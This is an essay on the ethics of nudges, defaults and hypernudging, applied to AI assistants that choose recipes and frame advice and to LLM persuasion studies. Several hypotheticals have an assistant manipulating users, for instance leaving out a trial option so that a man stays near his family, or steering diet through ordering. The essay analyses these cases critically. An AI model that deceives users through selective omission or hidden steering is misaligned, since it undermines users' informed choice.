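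Moles holds that manipulation and opportunism are presumptively wrong, partly because they subject one person to another's will. He thinks that problem can disappear when the influence is easy to resist. He also thinks a duty to others can justify manipulation. If a child is drowning in a shallow pond and Joe won't jump in because he fears the water is cold, Moles would allow someone to lie to him that it is warm. Whether this could justify a plant-based default depends on whether people have a duty to farm animals, which is disputed.

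### Reasoning with rules of thumb

Parmer (2023), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, tries to define nudges without assuming that they exploit people's biases. Critics often include that assumption in their definitions, which makes nudges sound wrong before any argument is made. Parmer starts from heuristics, rules of thumb for deciding based on a few considerations. One is to take the first option that is good enough. Another, which he calls the Status Quo Heuristic, is to do nothing if you don't know enough to make an informed choice.

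Parmer analyses a nudge as a feature of a situation that lets a person use a heuristic she is already disposed to use. A pension default, for example, gives an employee a plan to fall back on if she does nothing. Her own judgement that she knows too little about pensions triggers the heuristic. Even then, she could ask a colleague for advice and choose another plan instead of following it.

Parmer uses this analysis to ask whether nudges undermine self-guidance. Self-guidance means acting from one's own point of view, and it requires reasoning well. He argues that people can reason well with heuristics. Nobody has the time or memory to weigh every consideration, so a good rule must be one people can use. For example, when options have many features that tend to go together, counting an option's good and bad features can predict its quality better than a standard statistical method. Keeping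 a default also makes sense if an expert chose it as an implicit recommendation.

From this he derives three requirements for a responsible nudge:

- The heuristic has to be a good rule for the situation.
- The heuristic has to draw on the person's own view of what matters.
- She has to be able to set the heuristic aside when she sees a reason to.

Voting for a candidate because their name is first on the ballot doesn't draw on the voter's own view, since most voters would deny that being listed first is a reason to choose anyone. If a diner suspects that the canteen put the fruit first for profit, and she looks at everything before choosing, she sets a heuristic aside. Parmer knows of no direct test of whether reasons like her suspicion stop people from following a heuristic. If they don't, the worry about self-guidance becomes much stronger.

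Parmer's defence also covers only people who make some judgement. The Medicare patients who kept badly fitting drug plans mostly seem not to have considered the choice. If so, they had not concluded that they knew too little, so they were not using the Status Quo Heuristic as he states it. Hausman and Welch's objection is strongest for people like them.

People can be manipulated even when they reason well. Parmer imagines a grocer who puts his most profitable snacks by the entrance and better snacks, at about the same price, by the tills. Customers reasonably take the first snack that is good enough, and the grocer relies on this to sell them the worse ones. Parmer considers this manipulative. He thinks the grocer leaves customers' self-guidance intact but uses it to undermine some other aspect of their autonomy, though Parmer doesn't settle which. A supermarket's AI assistant could do the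 same by listing recipes for overstocked pork chops first for customers who sensibly take the first decent recipe.

### Whether nudges give reasons

The philosopher Neil Levy rejects the idea that nudges bypass reasoning. In *Nudge, nudge, wink, wink* (2019), he argues that well-designed nudges present reasons to mental mechanisms that exist to respond to such reasons. These mechanisms can be intelligent even when they are fast and unconscious. A person who keeps a default because it seems to be what most people need may be responding to evidence, even if she couldn't explain this. Levy concludes that refusing to nudge threatens autonomy, because it denies people good reasons.

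Ballot order is a difficult case for him, since being listed first is no reason to vote for a candidate. According to Parmer, he answers that a mechanism whose function is to respond to reasons can sometimes misfire. Parmer is sympathetic but objects that calling a mechanism fast and effortless describes only its symptoms. Without knowing more about how it works, we can't distinguish a reasoning mechanism that has misfired from one that never responded to reasons. The randomly assigned Medicare plans raise the same difficulty, since even a patient who took her plan as a recommendation was responding to a reason that didn't exist.

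Levy makes a stronger case for a narrower group of nudges in *Nudges in a post-truth world*. These "nudges to reason" change people's behavior by making them more responsive to genuine evidence. For example, if people tend to reject evidence from a source they dislike, someone could present it through one they trust. An assistant might cite a farming body instead of a vegan charity when both give the same figure for emissions. Geoff Keeling objected that Levy had not shown that such nudges respect autonomy. In *Nudges to reason*, Levy (2017) replied that Keeling had shown at most that they may threaten autonomy in certain uses and circumstances.

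### Informing, nudging and coercing

Hausman and Welch would prefer a canteen to post nutritional information and leave the food where it is. Lichtenberg (2016), in *For Your Own Good*, replies that the canteen still has to put both the food and the information in some order.

She illustrates this with a case that the legal scholar William Simon handled early in his career. His client, Mrs Jones, was a housekeeper in her sixties charged with leaving the scene of a minor traffic accident. Simon explained the advantages of a plea deal and then the disadvantages, ending with the comment that it "wouldn't be total justice", and Mrs Jones was ready to refuse it. A more experienced colleague then went over the same considerations, but he left the disadvantages of a trial until last and said slightly more about the remote risk of jail, and Mrs Jones took the deal.

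This is one anecdote, and the order was not the only difference between the two lawyers. But it fits the light-bulb experiments, in which the order of people's thoughts affected how strongly a default influenced them. Lichtenberg concludes that the distinction between informing and nudging almost never holds in real life.

Hausman and Welch partly anticipate this. They admit that an attempt at rational persuasion may succeed because of a soft smile or an air of authority, but they say that offering facts and valid arguments still differs greatly in aim from taking advantage of inattention. This seems right. A lawyer who tries to give a balanced account and fails is different from one who chooses the order to get the deal signed. A company could check its own aim by asking whether it would still list the curry first if the order made no difference to what people cooked.

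Lichtenberg also questions whether nudges impose anyone's will, since that phrase suggests that people can't escape them. She considers coercion the more serious intrusion and would generally prefer a nudge. Hausman and Welch's television example suggests that a hidden influence can be more intrusive than coercion, but the example is extreme because viewers can't resist a message they never notice. Diners, by contrast, can see the cakes behind the salad. A default that users could reverse but don't know about falls somewhere between these two cases.

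### Three things an assistant might do

Suppose an assistant does each of the following:

- It lists a chickpea curry first among three dinners so that more people will cook it.
- It tells the man with the job offer abroad that he can accept or decline. It leaves out the option of asking for a six-month trial because its makers want him to stay near his family.
- It recommends the curry, explains that this is for the sake of farm animals, and gives a chicken recipe as well.

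None of these philosophers was writing about assistants, so the table extends their arguments to the three cases.

| Account | Curry listed first | Trial left out | Curry recommended with the reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hausman and Welch | A push, though some order is unavoidable | Weakens his control over his own evaluation | Rational persuasion, if honest |
| Noggle | Not manipulation, unless the position creates a false belief | Manipulation, if he is meant to think he has only two options | Manipulation only if it aims at false beliefs or unfitting guilt |
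| Moles | Takes advantage of an existing tendency | Manipulation, as on Noggle's account | Neither, because it points out a relevant reason |
| Parmer | Compatible with reasoning well, but may still be manipulative | He may reason well and still be manipulated | Mostly information, which is not a nudge |
| Levy | Gives a reason only if the position indicates quality | Withholds a reason | Gives a reason openly |
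| Lichtenberg | Some order is unavoidable, so its purpose and effects matter | Some selection is unavoidable, but deception is not | Acceptable, though still selective |

The accounts come closest to agreeing about the missing trial. The omission is wrong because the man takes the list to be complete. Leaving meat out of a list of three dinners misleads people much less, because nobody assumes the list covers every possible dinner. It would also help if the assistant told the man that these were two possibilities among several.

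They disagree most about listing the curry first. Levy's defence fails if a user takes the curry's position as a sign that it suits her best, because the position doesn't indicate that. She may instead, like the grocer's customers, choose the curry because it is good enough. But the grocer's profits gave his customers no reason to buy the worse snacks, whereas the welfare of chickens may give her a reason to cook chickpeas. Whether the company manipulates her therefore depends partly on whether she has that reason, which people already dispute.

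Stating the real reason avoids much of this difficulty. Parmer observes that a good reasoner usually believes experts, but may stop believing one who says smoking is safe if she thinks a tobacco company pays him. A user can make a similar adjustment if the assistant tells her that its makers want people to eat less meat, but not if it only tells her, truthfully, that the curry is quick.

### The power to change a default

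A different objection, from the republican tradition in political philosophy, applies even to a default that is harmless, honest and easy to override. Republicans in this sense, of whom Philip Pettit is the best-known living defender, hold that a person is unfree if someone else has unchecked power to interfere with her, even if they never use it. The standard example is a slave whose kind master may let him do as he likes for years but could change his mind at any time.

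An AI company can likewise change a default at any time without asking anyone. A user who asks for chicken changes her own dinner, but the company can still set the next default. OpenAI's mistake with the "Extended" thinking time showed that a company can change even the settings users have chosen.

How serious this is depends on what the company could do with its power. The company has little power over what a user cooks if she would notice a new recipe default and could reverse it with a few words. It has more power over what she learns about an election, because she might not notice if the assistant began to favour one side.

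The philosopher Andreas Schmidt responds to this objection in *The Power to Nudge* (2017), which is about governments. He argues that nudging need not subject people to an alien will if it is suitably transparent and under democratic control. He adds that public nudges can limit the uncontrolled power of private companies to nudge. Lichtenberg similarly argues that if public bodies refuse to influence what people eat, PepsiCo will still try to get the most prominent spots in vending machines for its drinks.

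Barton and Grüne-Yanoff distinguish knowing about the practice as a whole, which democratic control requires, from knowing about each instance, which a person needs to opt out. They describe proposals by Lepenies and Malecka for a legal register of nudges and a nudge ombudsman. These would demand more than Thaler and Sunstein's publicity principle, which limits officials to policies they would be able and willing to defend in public. As Barton and Grüne-Yanoff note, the principle doesn't require officials to actually defend them.

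Schmidt's reply is harder to apply to an AI company, because voters can't remove its managers. OpenAI and Anthropic publish their rules, which the public can criticise but not change. A legislature could require companies to register defaults that promote a value, announce changes in advance, and answer complaints before an ombudsman. Companies would still choose the defaults, but they could no longer change them unnoticed. If the government chose the defaults instead, it would hold the power that republicans worry about, and courts and elections would have to constrain it.

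## Choosing a default by what users themselves want

A company could try to avoid ranking ways of life by setting whichever default its users want, following Thaler and Sunstein's test, "as judged by themselves". If a student wants to pass calculus, an assistant that gives her a hint serves her aim, and its makers need not think a life of learning is better than any other. The anti-perfectionist objected to the company's reason for setting a default, and in this case the reason is that the student wants to pass.

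In *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, Sunstein (2017) compares such nudges to a GPS device, which finds the route to a destination the driver has chosen. He calls this paternalism about means rather than ends. He adds that he and Thaler meant the test only to restrict what paternalists may do, not to rebut the charge of paternalism. So the test, if it works, addresses the complaint about contested ideals but not Quong's complaint that such help involves doubting people's competence.

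A default that promotes a value can't easily pass this test. An assistant could lean towards family only if the man with the job offer gave family that much weight himself. A plant-based default passes for users who have been meaning to eat less meat. For everyone else, the company can't justify it by citing the welfare of chickens, because only what the user wants counts. A company that applied the test honestly might well end up suggesting a meat dish, such as garlic chicken, by default.

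The test is easiest to apply when people already know what they want. Sunstein imagines Edna, a professor who thinks joining the pension plan is a terrific idea but hasn't got round to it. Her university enrols her automatically, and she is glad. He also includes people who struggle with self-control, such as a smoker who wishes he had never started and quits after seeing graphic pictures on the packet.

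According to Sunstein, the economist Robert Sugden doubts that people commonly admit to struggling with self-control. Sunstein asked about 200 people online, and 70 percent agreed that they had some issue of self-control. But his question began by telling them that many people believe they do, and most of those who agreed did so only "somewhat". People who admit to a weakness for crisps also may not want a company to do something about it.

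### When the default shapes the preference

In Sunstein's hardest case, Mary prefers whichever health insurance plan she is enrolled in by default, whether that is Bronze, which is cheap and covers less, or Gold, which costs more and covers more. Either way, she judges herself better off with the plan she has. Some people came to prefer Bing after being paid to try it, which suggests that a case like Mary's is plausible.

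A user who gets chickpea recipes for a year may be glad of them, but might have been just as glad of chicken recipes. Sunstein concedes that the test gives no single answer in such cases, though it still rules out defaults that people dislike after living with them. To choose among the rest, he suggests either studying people's welfare directly or looking at what informed people select when they have to choose.

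Investigating welfare directly requires deciding what welfare is, a question on which Sunstein and Thaler had declined to take sides. Relying on users' later approval has a different problem, because the default may itself produce that approval. Sunstein illustrates this with the end of *1984*, where the broken hero loves Big Brother. If users would come to like any of several defaults, their approval can't explain why the company chose one over the others. The company may have chosen it based on its own values, and then the anti-perfectionist's charge applies again.

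### A rational person inside the real one

Thaler and Sunstein describe bad decisions as ones that people would not have made if they had paid full attention and had complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. A designer might therefore rescue the test by working out what Mary would choose under those conditions and making that the default.

Economists call it preference purification when a designer tries to work out what users would prefer without psychological distortions. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that this approach treats a person as a perfectly rational agent with settled preferences, trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts them, and find no good psychological reason to believe in such an agent.

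Infante and colleagues give the example of an experiment with coffee mugs. Students who could choose between a mug and some money valued the mug at $3.12 (the median). Students who first received the mug and then said what they would sell it for valued it at $7.12. The gap looks irrational, but it doesn't show which price is the mistake. Infante and colleagues contrast this with customers who pay one supplier more for the same electricity they could buy from another. That is clearly a mistake, because everyone can agree that paying less is better.

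They illustrate this with Joe, who takes cake when the canteen puts cake at the front and fruit when it puts fruit there. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who shares Joe's feelings but has Einstein's intelligence, a computer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how the cake would affect his health and how much he would enjoy it, but he may still be unable to work out by reasoning how to weigh one against the other. If so, he makes no error by taking whatever is at the front, and Joe has no true preference for the canteen director to serve.

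This shows only that a true preference may be missing in some cases. Edna's seems clear enough. *The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification by appealing to structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together and doesn't require an inner agent who reasons perfectly. That would answer the psychological objection. But Joe would be consistent whether he always took cake or always took fruit, so consistency alone doesn't determine which he should put first. Hausman, whose earlier work Infante and colleagues criticise for endorsing purification, has since written that Thaler and Sunstein's use of it conflicts with evidence that people construct preferences when they face a choice. He proposes a different standard for judging when people choose badly.

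Purification also gives the designer a lot of discretion, because the designer has to decide what counts as an error. Anyone would agree that not knowing a curry contains peanuts is an error. But a company might also treat a taste for beef as mere habit, conclude that an attentive and informed user would prefer lentils, and present its own ranking as the user's. It could guard against this by counting only errors that users recognise when someone points them out.

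### People whom the default doesn't move

Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, offer a method that needs no theory of the mind's interior. They start from consistent choosers, the people who would pick the same option under either default. A researcher usually sees each person choose only once and so can't tell who the consistent choosers are. But she can count them. If *a* is the share of people who choose an option when it isn't the default, and *b* is the share who refuse it when it is, then

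share of consistent choosers who prefer the option = *a* ÷ (*a* + *b*).

In Johnson and Goldstein's organ-donation experiment, 42 percent opted in, 18 percent opted out and the other 40 percent followed the default. Of the 60 percent who would choose the same under either default, 70 percent (42 ÷ 60) favoured donation. Without further assumptions about what the other 40 percent want, the share of the whole population that prefers to donate could be anything from 42 to 82 percent.

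The calculation assumes that nobody rejects an option because it is the default, but some people do seem to. White and colleagues cite a study in which 75 percent of parents accepted a vaccine for their sons when the default was no vaccination, and only 52 percent when the default was vaccination. Unless that difference was due to chance, at least 23 percent of those parents would have chosen against whichever default they got.

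Ignoring defiers biases the estimate towards one half, so the majority looks smaller than it is. Suppose 5 percent of people in the donation experiment were defiers. They would be counted in both the 42 percent who opted in and the 18 percent who opted out. Without them, 37 percent of people would be consistently for donation and 13 percent consistently against, so 74 percent of consistent choosers would favour donation instead of 70 percent.

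Goldin and Reck also assume that consistent choosers choose what they really prefer. This can fail if people make the same mistake under both defaults. A user who always asks for steak because she believes that chickpeas contain no protein would count as preferring steak. They further assume that a person's preferences don't depend on the default, which Mary's case puts in doubt.

#### The people who follow

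The default decides the outcome only for users who follow it. Consistent choosers, who pick the same option whatever the default is, get what they want either way, sometimes with a little extra effort. A company that bases the default on consistent choosers' preferences is therefore using their wishes to decide what happens to the users who follow the default.

People who follow the default may want something different from consistent choosers. If the 79 percent who agreed to donate when they had to choose show what everyone wanted, then more than nine in ten of those who followed the default (37 of the 40 percent) preferred donation, compared with seven in ten consistent choosers. In pension data, Goldin and Reck also found that employees swayed by the default favoured enrolling more than the rest did. The donation figures are weaker evidence because the 79 percent comes from a separate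 group, so some of the difference may be chance, and because people may find it awkward to refuse when asked outright.

Goldin and Reck describe two reasons why people who follow a default might have different preferences from those who override it. A trait such as education could affect both what people want and how easily a default sways them. Or people may override a default only when they care a lot. The second reason seems likely to apply to recipes, where vegans and committed meat-eaters will ask for what they want and everyone else will cook what they are given. Researchers can correct for the first by comparing people with similar traits, but strength of feeling is harder to observe.

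Another remedy is to change how easily the default sways people without changing what they want. White and colleagues' two-second time limit does roughly this. Among hurried participants, 33 percent donated when the default was not to, and 22 percent refused when the default was to donate. With more time, the figures were 51 and 39 percent. So extra time turned about 35 percent of people from followers of the default into consistent choosers, split almost evenly between donating (18 percent) and refusing (17 percent). This is only a rough illustration because it pools several small experiments, but it lets us estimate what some of the followers wanted instead of guessing.

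Anyone persuaded by Infante and colleagues could decline to guess. Goldin and Reck note that if followers have no preference that counts, the analysis ends with the 70 percent. The company would then need a reason other than users' wishes for choosing a default on the followers' behalf.

For an assistant, the method can also reveal very little about what users prefer. In the earlier example, 90 percent of users keep a plant-based default, but only 12 percent ask for plants when the default is meat. This means 22 percent of users are consistent, choosing the same option under either default, and 55 percent of those prefer plants. Among all users, the share who prefer plants could be anywhere from 12 to 90 percent.

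### A default or a question

A company that can't tell what its users want could ask them. *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions* (Carroll, Choi and colleagues, 2009) studied an American firm that did this by accident. Until late 1997, new employees had 30 days to hand in a form saying whether they wanted to join the retirement plan, and about 95 percent handed it in. The firm then switched to a telephone system, and employees who didn't call were not enrolled. Three months after being hired, enrolment was 28 percentage points higher among employees who had to choose. On average, they also immediately chose a savings rate that later recruits took up to 30 months to reach.

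The study compares people hired in different years, not randomly assigned groups, and the firm changed other features of the plan at the same time. But most of those changes made joining more attractive, so the true effect of active choice may be larger.

Whether asking users is better than setting a default depends on how many people the default would suit. Suppose that living with the wrong option causes a user 10 units of trouble, and that switching from the default or answering the question causes 2. Suppose also that the default is wrong for 40 percent of users, and that half of them switch.

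| | Share of users | Cost to each | Average per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default suits them | 60% | 0 | 0 |
| Default is wrong and they switch | 20% | 2 | 0.4 |
| Default is wrong and they stay | 20% | 10 | 2.0 |
| **Total with a default** | | | **2.4** |
| **Active choice** | 100% | 2 | **2.0** |

Active choice is better in this case. Mismatched users lose 6 each on average, so the two designs do equally well when a third of users are mismatched, and the default is better when fewer are. If no mismatched users switched, active choice would be better whenever more than a fifth of users were mismatched. If they all switched, a default would never do worse than asking everyone.

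Carroll and colleagues reach similar conclusions with a fuller model, in which the effort of switching varies from day to day and people put off doing it. Active choice works best when people want different things and procrastinate badly, but a default in the middle of the range works better when they want much the same thing.

The best default can sometimes be one that many people leave immediately. People may put up with a slightly unsuitable default for years, but they switch at once from a very unsuitable one and end up better off. This contradicts the intuition, which Carroll and colleagues find in Sunstein and Thaler, that a good default "minimizes the number of opt-outs". Such a default works only if people notice that it is bad for them, and most of the Medicare patients with badly fitting drug plans did not.

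Active choice works poorly when people don't know enough to choose well. If one user in ten picked the wrong option when asked, the average loss from active choice in the example would be 3.0 per user, and the default would be better as long as fewer than half of users were mismatched. Carroll and colleagues therefore favour asking employees how much to save, which they probably know best, but giving them a default choice of funds.

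We can apply the same calculation, with the same invented costs, to the organ-donation figures. If 79 percent of people want to donate, the donor default leaves 3 percent with the wrong outcome and costs 0.66 per person, while the non-donor default costs 4.54. If the true figure is 70 percent, as it is among consistent choosers, the costs are 1.56 and 3.64. Active choice costs 2.0, so the donor default has the lowest cost on either estimate. But a person who objects to donation on religious grounds may lose far more than someone who missed the chance to sign up. On the 70 percent estimate, raising the cost of unwanted donation from 10 to 14 makes active choice better.

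#### What the sum leaves out

The sum counts only the effort of choosing. Some people want to make the decision themselves, and a student who has picked hints over full solutions may stick with them longer than one who got them by default. If being asked were worth 1 to each user, the net cost of active choice would fall to 1.0, and it would be the better option once a sixth of users were mismatched. Others would rather not be asked, and Carroll and colleagues recognise that some people would welcome a benign third party who decided for them.

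An average also doesn't show how losses are distributed among users. In the example, everyone loses 2 under active choice, while under the default a fifth of users lose 10 and most lose nothing. If defaults always follow the majority, the same people may lose repeatedly, such as those whose religion restricts what they eat. The average also leaves out harm to anyone besides the user, including the chickens.

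The sum also leaves out the company's reasons, and active choice has a clear advantage there. Carroll and colleagues consider it a type of paternalism, because it makes people think about a problem, but one that "does not presuppose an answer". An assistant could spend a few seconds asking a new user whether she eats meat, then use her answer for hundreds of dinners. It could also ask the man with the job offer what matters most to him before it lists any considerations. The company would still choose which questions to ask and how to word them, but it would not have to decide how much he should care about his family.

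## Personalised defaults and hypernudging

Asking users works for a few questions, but most people don't want to answer one before every dinner, email and playlist. A company that has seen a user choose fifty dinners may be able to set a personalised default instead, which is a default set separately for each user from a prediction of what that user wants or needs. When two neighbours ask for a quick dinner, one can get lentils and the other chicken without either being asked for a preference.

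### Sunstein's case for guessing

Sunstein defends personalised defaults in his book *Choosing Not to Choose* and in several papers. In *Impersonal Default Rules vs. Active Choices vs. Personalized Default Rules* (2012), he argues that a single default fails people whose circumstances are unusual, while active choice takes up everyone's time and leads to mistakes when people don't understand the options. A personalised default can suit different people without making any of them choose. He concludes that such defaults offer "almost all of the advantages of active choosing without the disadvantages", at least when people can trust whoever sets them. In *Deciding by Default*, he adds that defaults can promote autonomy in a sense, because they save time that people can use for other choices.

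A company can base its prediction on a user's own past choices, on the choices of people who resemble her, or on facts such as her age. Sunstein cites evidence that fitting default retirement plans to employees' circumstances, especially their age, can raise enrolment in the default plan by 60 percent. A personalised default can also change whenever the person does, even hourly.

Sunstein points out that families already work this way. Spouses order for each other in restaurants, and friends pick holidays without asking about every detail. The comparison is a little generous to software, since a spouse usually wants the other person to enjoy the meal, while a supermarket may want to sell surplus stock. Sunstein also admits in a footnote that people often misjudge what their family and friends like.

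In the earlier calculation, a user lost 10 units by keeping a wrong option and 2 by switching. The average loss was 2.4 units with a common default and 2.0 when everyone was asked. If a predicted default is right for 85 percent of users and half of the others switch, the average loss falls to 0.9 units.

But as Doerfler points out in *Affording Choice*, a review of Sunstein's book, people accept a default more readily when they trust whoever set it. A user who has had twenty good recipes has little reason to question the next one. If only one in ten mismatched users switches, the loss rises to about 1.4.

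| | Default is wrong for | Users left with the wrong option | Users who keep the default | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common default, half of mismatched users switch | 40% | 20% | 80% | 2.4 |
| Personalised default, half switch | 15% | 7.5% | 92.5% | 0.9 |
| Personalised default, one in ten switches | 15% | 13.5% | 98.5% | 1.4 |

Personalisation is still the better option on these invented figures. Even with so few people switching, it would have to be wrong for more than about 22 percent of users before asking everyone became the better option. But users who trust the system correct fewer of its mistakes, and this also makes the mistakes harder for the company to notice, because it sees 98.5 percent of users keeping a default that suits only 85 percent.

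### A nudge that responds

Yeung (2017), in *‘Hypernudge’*, introduced that word for nudging that is personalised and continuously updated from data on how people respond. In a recipe app, it would work as a loop:

1. The app collects data, such as which recipes a user opens, how long she looks at them and what time it is.
2. It predicts which suggestion she is likely to accept.
3. It rearranges what she sees, perhaps by putting a bean chilli at the top.
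4. It records whether she picks the chilli, scrolls past it or closes the app.
5. It updates its prediction and rearranges the options again.

The company can also store her response for some other use, or combine it with other people's data and change what those people see.

Yeung compares a speed hump with Google Maps. Neither forces a driver to do anything. A driver who doesn't mind the jolt can take the hump at speed, and one who ignores an instruction from Google Maps gets a new instruction for the road she is now on. The hump is crude because it also slows ambulances on their way to an emergency, whereas a nudge that responds to data can make exceptions.

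Yeung worries about the same features that make the technique precise. A company can adjust its influence to each person without their noticing, using software that outsiders can't inspect. One change to Facebook's feed can also affect millions of users at once, whereas a speed hump affects one or two cars at a time.

She calls this influence extraordinarily strong, but her argument is conceptual and she doesn't measure any effects. She also relies on Bovens's remark that nudges work best in the dark, which most later experiments on disclosure don't support. Her argument about omissions is better. Leaving out relevant information can deceive people, and they can hardly ever detect it. For example, if an app stops showing a user beef recipes, the user sees only a page of appealing dinners.

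### Why consent may not settle it

Yeung gives several reasons to doubt that a company can justify all this by saying that users accepted its terms. Most people don't read privacy policies, and she cites an estimate that reading them all would take a person 244 hours a year. A short, plain notice leaves out what people need to know, but a complete one would overwhelm them. People also judge each request for data separately, although the harm may come from all of them together.

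People's wishes about privacy are unstable. Yeung cites research in which people who were unsure what to disclose took cues from their surroundings, including the default settings. A company that asks for permission through a default setting can therefore help produce the consent it needs.

Sunstein suggests personalising the privacy setting too, so that someone who cares strongly about privacy gets strict protection automatically. This is rather circular, because the company has to monitor her to learn her preference. He recommends active choice in cases of doubt. That is a better answer, though the design of the question can still influence her choice.

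Companies also use data in ways they didn't foresee. In 2014, Facebook researchers reported that they had altered the feeds of nearly 700,000 people to test whether other users' emotions affected what those people posted. Facebook said they had consented by accepting its terms of service. Yeung replies that users couldn't reasonably have expected such an experiment, and that Facebook probably hadn't thought of it when it wrote the terms.

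She also argues that consent to the use of data is not consent to deception. She imagines a platform that favours certain election candidates in its users' feeds. Notifying users that the feed serves the company's commercial success would not authorise this, but notifying them that it encourages people to favour the company's preferred candidates might, if they read the notice. Similarly, users learn much less from "we personalise your suggestions" than from "we suggest meatless dinners on evenings when you seem tired and less likely to object".

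Yeung thinks that even proper consent would not address every concern. She argues that tools shape how people see the world and themselves, and that people have fewer shared or unexpected experiences when each is shown a different selection of the world. She compares users' agreement to that of a compulsive gambler in a casino that adapts its machines to him. The comparison is plausible for a feed designed to keep people scrolling, but it seems exaggerated for someone who wants an idea for dinner.

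### Mills on systems of nudges

Mills (2022), in *Finding the ‘nudge’ in hypernudge*, defines hypernudges as "systems of nudges which change over time and in response to feedback", so personalisation alone does not make a nudge a hypernudge. He describes a scheme that texted American high-school students about their applications for college funding. Students who hadn't begun got a message telling them to begin, and those halfway through got one telling them to finish. The messages were personalised, but they changed only at set times and needed little more than a short computer script.

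If Mills is right, it is a mistake to judge a hypernudge one suggestion at a time, as Saghai's test of easy resistibility would. Each suggestion might pass that test, but the whole system may still impose burdens that no single nudge does. Mills describes three.

Hypernudges can carry a greater burden of avoidance, meaning that they take more effort to escape. A driver who takes a speed hump too fast is already past it, but a hypernudge can continue after she ignores it. In Mills's comic example, when a person declines to donate his organs, nobody from the transport department chases him down the street to ask about just his kidneys. An adaptive system does something similar when it answers a refusal with a new offer. Mills cites the philosopher Marjolein Lanzing's view that people can escape a hypernudge only by leaving the service. Leaving is easy with a map app, but harder with a social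 network that all their friends use.

Another is the burden of understanding. Researchers have proposed letting people decide how a feed ranks posts, for example by giving 25 percent of the weight to how recent a post is and 50 percent to how many people liked it. Mills doubts this would help much, because a user still wouldn't know how the software measures a quality such as similarity to what she has read before. In 2013, a Facebook engineering manager said the company's feed used up to 100,000 factors, so letting users adjust a handful of them would leave most of the control with Facebook.

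Mills calls the last one the burden of experimentation, because a system has to try things on people to learn what works. He cites reports that Google Maps has sent drivers on slower routes to collect data on poorly mapped roads. Those drivers lose a few minutes to improve the map for other people. He also cites reports that TikTok sometimes shows people videos they may not like in order to learn about them.

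### An adaptive nudging system built on language models

Santilli, Alipour and Moghaddam (2026), in *Designing Adaptive Digital Nudging Systems with LLM-Driven Reasoning*, show how a designer might build such a system with language models. Their prototype encourages people to save energy at home. The user sees a dashboard of her appliances, where she can switch devices on or off and change how long they run. Behind it, the system works as follows:

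1. It records her clicks, how long she hesitates, her device, the time of day and, through a camera, her facial expressions.
2. A language model classifies her thinking as intuitive or analytical.
3. A language model also judges how ready she is to change, on a scale that runs from not having considered it to keeping up a new habit, and rates her attention as high, medium or low.
4. Using this profile, a language model picks one of 23 nudging strategies, such as a reminder at the right moment or a comparison.
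5. The system writes a short message that uses her own consumption data, and adjusts the font size, colours and type of chart.
6. It shows her the message with an explanation of why she got it.
7. She can give the message a thumbs up or down, and the history of earlier nudges informs the next choice of strategy.

The design also includes ethical checks. One module is meant to intercept every nudge before it reaches the user, and another to watch for bias. Santilli and colleagues showed the plans to 13 software architects. One liked that the ethics check was separate from the part that writes the nudges, because this made the check possible to test and audit.

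In the working prototype, however, the two modules add instructions to the language models' prompts, telling the models to follow European law, avoid manipulative strategies and protect vulnerable users. The model that writes the nudge therefore also has to check it, and the researchers describe no separate model or person that inspects the finished message. Another architect worried that an update to the underlying model could change how the system classifies people, and so change their nudges, even though nobody had altered the design.

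Santilli and colleagues tested the prototype on only 15 users, in sessions of 20 to 30 minutes. On average, users rated the nudges 4.73 out of 5 for being helpful and appropriate, and the explanations 4.27. Everyone looked happier afterwards according to facial-expression software, but the average score rose only from 0.00017 to 0.00050 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers did not compare the system's judgements about people with established psychological measures. The test shows that such a system can run, but it does not show that the system changes behaviour, because there was no control group and the researchers did not measure whether anyone went on to use less energy.

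The system classed 11 of the 15 users as intuitive thinkers and two as having low attention. Moles's defence of nudges, that they disrespect nobody in particular, doesn't cover a system that gives one woman a simpler message because it has classed her as inattentive.

### Whether personalisation adds influence

Experiments so far have found mixed evidence that a system influences a person more when it knows her well. Most of them have tested this with persuasive messages.

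*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test, in which 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. The researchers personalised some conversations by telling the model what the person thought and why, training it on conversations that included personal details such as age and party, or using such details to select the reply most likely to persuade that person.

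Personalisation moved opinions by an extra 0.43 percentage points on average (95 percent confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no personalisation method added more than 1 point. Models with a basic instruction to be persuasive moved opinions by 8.34 points, and telling them to focus on facts and evidence added another 2.29. A company that wants to influence its users would apparently gain more from a better general argument than from a profile of each person. However, the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

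The small figure probably understates how much effect adapting to a person can have. Even without a profile, the model could respond to whatever the person said, so the experiment measured only what a profile adds to a conversation that is already partly personal. The profiles also contained much less than an assistant might learn from a year of someone's questions about her health, work and family.

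Other studies have found larger effects, though some are hard to interpret. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) describes four studies from 2024, with 1,788 participants in total, in which personalised messages from ChatGPT had significantly more influence than non-personalised ones. It also describes a debate experiment with 900 people, in which GPT-4 with personal information had 81.2 percent higher odds of persuading someone than a human without it. That comparison changes both the persuader and the information, so it can't show how much the information contributed.

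*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) reports two studies of donation appeals. Personalised appeals raised more than generic ones in the second study but not in the first. In both studies, appeals that the researchers had tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones, perhaps because readers could tell that the message was meant for someone else. People may therefore be more wary of a mismatched message than of a mismatched default, which gives them no obvious sign of the mistake.

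Earlier research also suggests caution about the effects of personalisation. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study that had explicitly used personalisation, and *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) describes earlier work in which personalisation added only modestly to a well-written generic message. *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025) cites research in which political adverts matched to people's personalities were slightly more persuasive.

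Personalisation might affect how much people trust an assistant. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes experiments on conversations about charity. Changing an AI's emotional language and apparent personality altered people's trust and empathy, but did not consistently change their donations. If personalising an assistant also increases trust, users could be less likely to check its defaults, even when its arguments are no more convincing.

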